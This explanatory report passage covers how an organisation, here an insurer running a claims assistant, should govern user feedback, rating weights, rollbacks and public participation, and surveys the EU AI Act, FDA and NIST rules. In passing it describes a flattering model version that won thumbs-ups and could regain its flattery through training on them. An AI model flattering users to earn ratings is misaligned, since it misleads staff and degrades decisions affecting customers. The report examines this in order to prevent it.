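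The first stage can miss rare faults. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 answers and the first office gets 5,000, there is a 61% chance that the office won't see it. The office may also handle few of the claims that cause trouble, so the second stage should include different kinds of work. Waiting longer between stages gives slow problems time to appear, but it also leaves people using the old version, with its known faults, for longer. In April 2025, OpenAI took two days to release its update to everyone, then spent the next two days monitoring the results.

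Rollback limits the damage from faults that get through every earlier check. The insurer needs to keep the old model, its prompt and its settings, and practise restoring them before an emergency. It should not automatically restore the old documents, or the assistant might start applying the 60-day limit on empty houses again.

After a rollback, an assessor still has to review the claims that staff decided using the withdrawn version's answers. Engineers should also keep ratings of those answers out of training until someone has checked them. A flattering version may have collected many thumbs-ups, and training on them could bring back the flattery that made the insurer withdraw it.

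## Deciding whose feedback is used

Somebody at the insurer needs the authority to order a rollback and to decide whether ratings from the withdrawn version can ever be used in training. If the insurer hasn't named that person, the engineer who runs the training decides by default, perhaps without noticing there was a choice.

### Six decisions that need an owner

The table suggests an owner for each decision. The product owner is the manager responsible for what the assistant does and when it changes.

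| Decision | Example at the insurer | Owner | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which signals to collect | Whether to log rephrased questions as complaints | Product owner | Staff representatives, privacy officer |
| Who labels | Whether engineers may grade answers about flood claims | Senior assessor | Lead engineer |
| How to weight groups | How much a handler's rating counts against an assessor's | Head of claims | Any group that loses weight |
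| Which items enter training | Whether to use thumbs-ups from a withdrawn version | Lead engineer, under written rules | Senior assessor |
| Who may block a release | Whether missing time limits are serious enough to stop it | Senior assessor for accuracy, privacy officer for data | Product owner, by appeal to the head of claims |
| Who answers people who gave feedback | Telling eleven handlers that the shed answers are fixed | Product owner | Anyone who got no answer |

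Weighting is easy to overlook because it happens even if nobody chooses the weights. If the insurer trains on ratings as they arrive, each person's influence is proportional to the number of ratings they send. Two handlers sent 30% of the month's thumbs-downs, so they would have 30% of the influence over what the assistant learns to avoid. Capping ratings per person or removing unreliable raters also changes the weights. At Meta, the choice between a weight of 0.1 and 0.3 on heart reactions determined how far users' enjoyment could outweigh paid annotators' judgements of helpfulness.

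An assessor's power to block a release has to hold even when most people want to go ahead. If she can only advise, her doubts can be overridden, as OpenAI overrode testers' doubts in April 2025. The head of claims may need to overrule her occasionally, but should have to give her written reasons.

The last decision, about replying to people who gave feedback, is the most likely to be left unassigned, because a reply doesn't change the model. In a playbook on AI risk, NIST, the US standards agency, advises organizations to share users' feedback as well as act on it, and to track how long they take to respond to faults and repair them. The insurer can reply with little effort because the "later use" field in each feedback record already contains most of the reply. A handler whose complaint was mistaken should get a reply too, or she may keep sending the same complaint.

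Writing these choices down lets other people challenge them. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed a document for systems trained with rewards that would list which kinds of feedback the designers included, which performance measures they considered, why they thought their choices appropriate, and when the document should be revised. They argue that choosing a reward often amounts to making public policy, and that courts and outside auditors can't examine a choice nobody recorded. For the insurer, a single page could record that an assessor's verdict overrides any number of thumbs-ups on a question of policy, that the head of claims decided this in June, and that the rule will be reviewed if assessors agree with each other less often.

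### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Can decide the same day | Often judged on usage and cost | Routine fixes, urgent withdrawals |
| Expert panel | Knows what a correct answer is | Underestimates the burden on users | Labels, guidelines, blocking on accuracy |
| Cross-functional board | Brings conflicts into the open | Slow, and responsibility can blur | Weights between groups, release rules |
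| Affected community | Knows the consequences of errors | Hard to say who speaks for it | Aims, acceptable harms, appeals |

A product owner who is rewarded for how often staff use the assistant has a reason to favour whatever staff like. Assessors don't have that incentive, but they work under less time pressure than handlers, so they may ask for more detail than handlers can use. A panel that always reports a single verdict hides its members' disagreements.

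A cross-functional board might include a claims handler, an assessor, an engineer and the privacy officer. It is useful when each group has a legitimate interest and no group can see all the drawbacks of a decision. It is a poor way to handle an urgent fault. In that case, the product owner should act first and explain the decision to the board afterwards.

The assistant affects more people than those who can give it a thumbs-down, including customers who may not know it exists but whose insurance claims it influences. A panel of customers could judge whether a rejection letter explains how to challenge the decision, or whether wrongly rejecting a claim is worse than wrongly paying one. It couldn't decide whether a policy covers a burst pipe, because that depends on the contract. Twelve volunteers with time for meetings may also differ from customers who have just lost a house or a parent.

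The insurer can divide the decisions by letting the product owner make reversible changes, giving the senior assessor a veto on accuracy and having a board set the weights. A customer panel could have the right to put a problem on the board's agenda and get a written answer.

### A conflict over short answers

Suppose the engineers build two versions of the assistant. One gives a ruling in a sentence or two, while the other adds every condition that might apply. Claims handlers prefer the short answer in 70% of their 1,000 comparisons, but assessors prefer it in only 20% of their 50.

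If the insurer pools all the comparisons, the short version wins with 710 of 1,050 votes, or 68%. If it gives the two groups equal weight, the short version gets (70% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 45% and loses. The short version wins only when the handlers' weight is above 60%, so whoever sets the weight decides the result.

It is better to work out what each group knows. The handlers know how long an answer takes to read, and the assessors know which conditions can change a decision. If the conditions add 15 seconds to each of 200,000 answers a month, staff spend another 833 hours reading. If the senior assessor checks 500 short answers and finds ten in which a missing condition would have reversed the ruling, that suggests about 4,000 such answers a month. Including a condition only in those would add about 17 hours of reading.

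The assistant can't identify those 4,000 answers perfectly. If it is cautious and adds a condition to 20,000 answers, that would take 83 hours, a tenth of the time the full version would take. The board could therefore decide that each answer should begin with the ruling, followed by any condition that could reverse it for the claim at hand, with the rest behind a link. Handlers would decide on the layout, and assessors would decide which conditions count. Assessors could block a version that omits those conditions, however well handlers rate it.

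Some disagreement would remain. Assessors may want a condition that matters in one claim out of 500, and handlers may reasonably find this excessive. The insurer must then choose between saving staff time and reducing the risk to customers, who took part in neither set of comparisons. The head of claims should make that choice openly, after hearing from the customer panel. Otherwise it would be made out of sight, through the weights used in training.

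### How an average hides a minority

Pooling can also hide a strong preference within one group. Suppose staff who handle ordinary claims provide 90% of the ratings of two letter styles, and they choose the brisk style over the warm one 60% of the time. The other 10% come from staff who write to bereaved families, and they choose the brisk style 5% of the time. Overall, the brisk style is chosen 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5% of the time. This looks like a mild preference shared by everyone, and a model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to send brisk letters to bereaved families.

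The usual method of training a reward model has a related problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters differ in ways that the model's input doesn't record, training on their pooled comparisons implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point each time a rater places it above another.

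Suppose each rater's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Of 100 raters, 55 rank a bare ruling first, a ruling with one condition second and a ruling with every condition last. The other 45 rank one condition first, every condition second and the bare ruling last. The bare ruling scores 55 × 2 = 110 points. The ruling with one condition scores 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145 and wins, although 55 raters prefer the bare ruling to it. If the engineers had left out the ruling with every condition, the bare ruling would have won by 55 to 45. So the person who picks the answers to compare also has some control over the result. The compromise may well be the better choice, but nobody voted to adopt the scoring rule that selected it.

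The simplest protection is to separate the results by group. If groups prefer different styles, the insurer can give them different versions, as it did with the bereavement letters. It shouldn't vary the facts, because a policy covers the same damage whichever team is asking.

A team can also choose its raters deliberately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how individual annotators would label a comment, then lets the operator specify who is on the jury. This makes the weighting visible but still leaves it up to the operator. Moderators who tried the system chose juries that were more diverse than the annotators in the original data, which changed 14% of the verdicts.

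Raising a small group's weight makes the combined score less precise. Twenty ratings split evenly have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If they count for half of the combined score, they alone give it a margin of error of about 11 points. The insurer should collect more ratings from a small group before giving it much weight, or ask the group's members directly what they need.

### Projects that shared the decision

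Wikipedia's volunteers had unusually direct control over a set of models called ORES, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015. The models estimate whether an edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith. Volunteers on each language's Wikipedia labelled a sample of edits to train the model for their language (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020, *ORES*). They could also build their own tools using the models' scores and choose the score at which a tool acted.

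Italian volunteers used a public page to collect edits that the model had wrongly flagged, and noticed that many contained the word "ha". The developers had put it on a list of informal words because it represents laughter in several languages, but in Italian it means "has". The developers removed the word from the list and released a new model. The volunteers could find the fault without understanding the training code, and they had a place to report it where the developers would look.

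The Wikimedia Foundation has since moved its models to another service and introduced some that learn from edits the community has reverted. These newer models cover many more languages without anyone having to label edits. Learning from reverts also removes the step in which people deliberately decide what counts as damage, and if editors use a model's scores to find edits to revert, a self-reinforcing loop could form.

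In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave formal votes to people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organizations that need it. Someone has to decide who gets each donation, and the neediest recipient may be a long drive away. Donors, volunteers, recipients and the charity's staff each built a model of their own views, either by repeatedly choosing between two possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule. For each new donation, each person's model ranked the recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

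The participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff almost half of the total weight and donors the least. In a test on past donations, the resulting algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making journeys much longer. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the exercise revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. However, few people took part, and the comparison used historical data. A model of someone's views can go out of date, so people need a way to change their vote.

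In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, in an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants could vote on each other's statements and add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Polis, the online platform they used, grouped people who voted alike. The researchers then favoured statements that had support in every group, using a score that multiplies the groups' approval rates.

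Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects a smaller group. Suppose 90% of a group containing four-fifths of participants approve of a statement, but only 20% of the other group do. Its average approval is 76%, but its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 65% of each group supports has a lower average but a score of about 0.42, so it ranks higher. However, something one group badly needs can be left out because another group is indifferent to it.

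The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. A model trained on the public's principles did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. For Claude 3, Anthropic later adopted a principle on disability rights from the project. But the company had chosen the question, screened the statements and decided what to adopt. The 2023 project did not give the public a continuing role in writing the rules. After consulting outside experts, Anthropic's own staff wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026.

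In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods of setting rules for AI. In 2025, for its collective alignment project, it asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. The researchers compared these rankings with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. They found broad agreement. OpenAI changed some passages that participants disagreed with, and put off or declined other changes. It published the data so that outsiders could examine the disagreements, but participants had no vote on which ones would lead to a change.

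These projects differ most in what happens when participants and the organization disagree. Wikipedia's volunteers could decline to use a model. The food charity's participants had votes in the algorithm, although the charity could have stopped using it. Anthropic and OpenAI could set aside any input they didn't accept.

### Voice without power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization points to people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They note that much participation is work, such as labelling images or correcting a chatbot, and is often done without pay or recognition. In consultation, an organization asks for people's opinions, usually for a short time and on questions it has chosen. Sloane and colleagues contrast both work and consultation with participation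 as justice, which needs lasting relationships and a real shift in power.

The criticism goes back to Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which called consultation a form of tokenism when citizens had no assurance that officials would act on their views. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied similar ideas to AI in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. After reviewing published projects and interviewing 12 researchers and practitioners, they found that most participation was consultative and that participants seldom had a say in a project's basic aims.

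The American Civil Liberties Union objected to this limited role in its comments on a draft of NIST's framework for AI risk. It argued that communities affected by AI should be "key decision-makers", with protections they can act on and resources to support them.

One reply to the critics is that consultation sometimes changes the product. The disability principle reached a widely used model, and the Italian volunteers got their model fixed by reporting a pattern. The critics can fairly answer that both organizations could have ignored the suggestions, so these successes depended on goodwill.

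A harder objection is that the participants who would hold the power instead are seldom elected, and those with the most time may get the most influence. Affected people also disagree with one another. For example, a customer with a large claim and one worried about premiums may differ on how strictly the insurer should read its policies. And if the assistant causes harm, the insurer has to answer for it in court, but a panel of volunteers doesn't. These are good arguments against giving one panel control over everything, but weaker ones against giving people specific powers, such as a right of appeal, that don't require them to represent anyone else.

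Small teams also object that consulting people takes too many resources. The insurer can't run a Polis vote before every prompt change, but most changes don't need one, and the rules that matter most, such as who can block a release, rarely change. Publishing what the customer panel asked for, what the insurer did about it and why would take little work. Such a panel should be judged by whether it has ever led the insurer to do something it would not otherwise have done.

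### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, and on deployers, which use it in their work. An insurer that builds and uses its own assistant is both. The duties below apply only to high-risk systems. The act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the handling of home insurance claims, so these duties probably don't apply to the insurer's assistant.

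| Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 (providers) | Limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| Article 26 (deployers) | Monitor the system, assign competent oversight and inform the provider | The same dates |
| Article 72 (providers) | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its present effect |

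The first two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July. The EU postponed the original date for the listed uses, 2 August 2026, because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up authorities to enforce the rules.

Article 15's duty on feedback loops concerns systems that "continue to learn" after release. The duty is less clear for a model that stays fixed until engineers retrain it every few months. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as covering systems that learn online, from new data as it arrives. Other systems may still fall under the article's general requirement to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A team would be unwise to rely on the distinction, because a periodically retrained fraud model can reinforce its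 own mistakes just as an online one can. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, argues more broadly that the act leaves a gap in its treatment of bias that emerges during use.

The same article also covers planted feedback. According to the European Commission's text, providers' security measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent and detect attempts to manipulate the training data.

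The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of a system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who can't stop anything would not meet this requirement. Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.

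Employers also must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26 doesn't give those workers a vote on the system or on how the employer uses their corrections. For financial institutions, following the governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the general monitoring duty.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter IX*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to gather performance data "actively and systematically", from deployers or other sources, and use it to check that the system still complies. Collecting complaints without analysing them would not be enough. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal a hidden feedback loop between two companies' models.

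Article 72 was outside the postponed chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the act became generally applicable, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the article as in force from that day for AI in certain regulated products. It may have little practical effect for now, because providers are supposed to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The guidance will include a voluntary template instead of the compulsory one the original act required.

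The amended act also exempts high-risk systems released before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the European Union, this lets companies keep selling an unchanged design without new certification. Tech Policy Press quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as calling the exemption "a loophole", and Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, as saying that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside the rules indefinitely.

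The exemption may discourage a company from redesigning a system in response to complaints if the redesign would bring the system under the act. Routine retraining might not count as a significant change of design, but a company that relies on this should record why it thinks so.

### Plans agreed in advance, and NIST's framework

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they expect. The FDA reviews this plan when it reviews the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

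For example, the maker of a device that detects strokes in scans might plan to retrain it each year on radiologists' corrections. The plan could specify who labels the scans, which patients the test set must include and how accurate the new version has to be. If a retrained version missed that target, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. A change the plan doesn't cover, such as detecting a different disease, could need a new submission. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when one is necessary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

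This approach settles who decides before anyone has seen the results, which makes it harder to relax the rules for a version people like. It works less well for unforeseen faults, which feedback often reveals. The recommendations are also nonbinding, as the FDA notes at the top of its December 2024 version. The insurer isn't subject to them, but it could use the same kind of plan for retraining its assistant.

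NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and applies to any industry. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and notes that the actions are not a checklist and that a revised version is in progress. Two items directly concern feedback. Under the first, organizations should have policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. Under the second, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, they should let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and make these processes part of how they evaluate the system.

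An appeal does more for a person than a rating does, because somebody has to reconsider the decision. If a customer appeals a rejected claim and wins, the insurer should correct both the claim and the assistant's answer. But the framework lets each organization decide how much weight to give outside feedback, so it doesn't give affected communities the decision-making role the ACLU asked for.

NIST's own review in March 2026, by Rao and colleagues, found little research behind such advice. It lists "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" among the gaps in monitoring deployed systems. The term here covers both feedback channels and the ways people and systems influence each other. One workshop participant said that people were not thinking enough about the loop between the human and the system. Others asked how to include the public's views in monitoring and how teams bring customers'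 latest feedback into fine-tuning.

The finding is based on gaps identified by workshop participants and in the reviewed literature, not on a measurement of how much research exists. Participants also pointed to practical obstacles, including the cost of monitoring, the lack of incentives to report incidents and the difficulty of trusting companies to check their own compliance. The questions Rao and colleagues leave open include who should be responsible for monitoring a system once it is in use.
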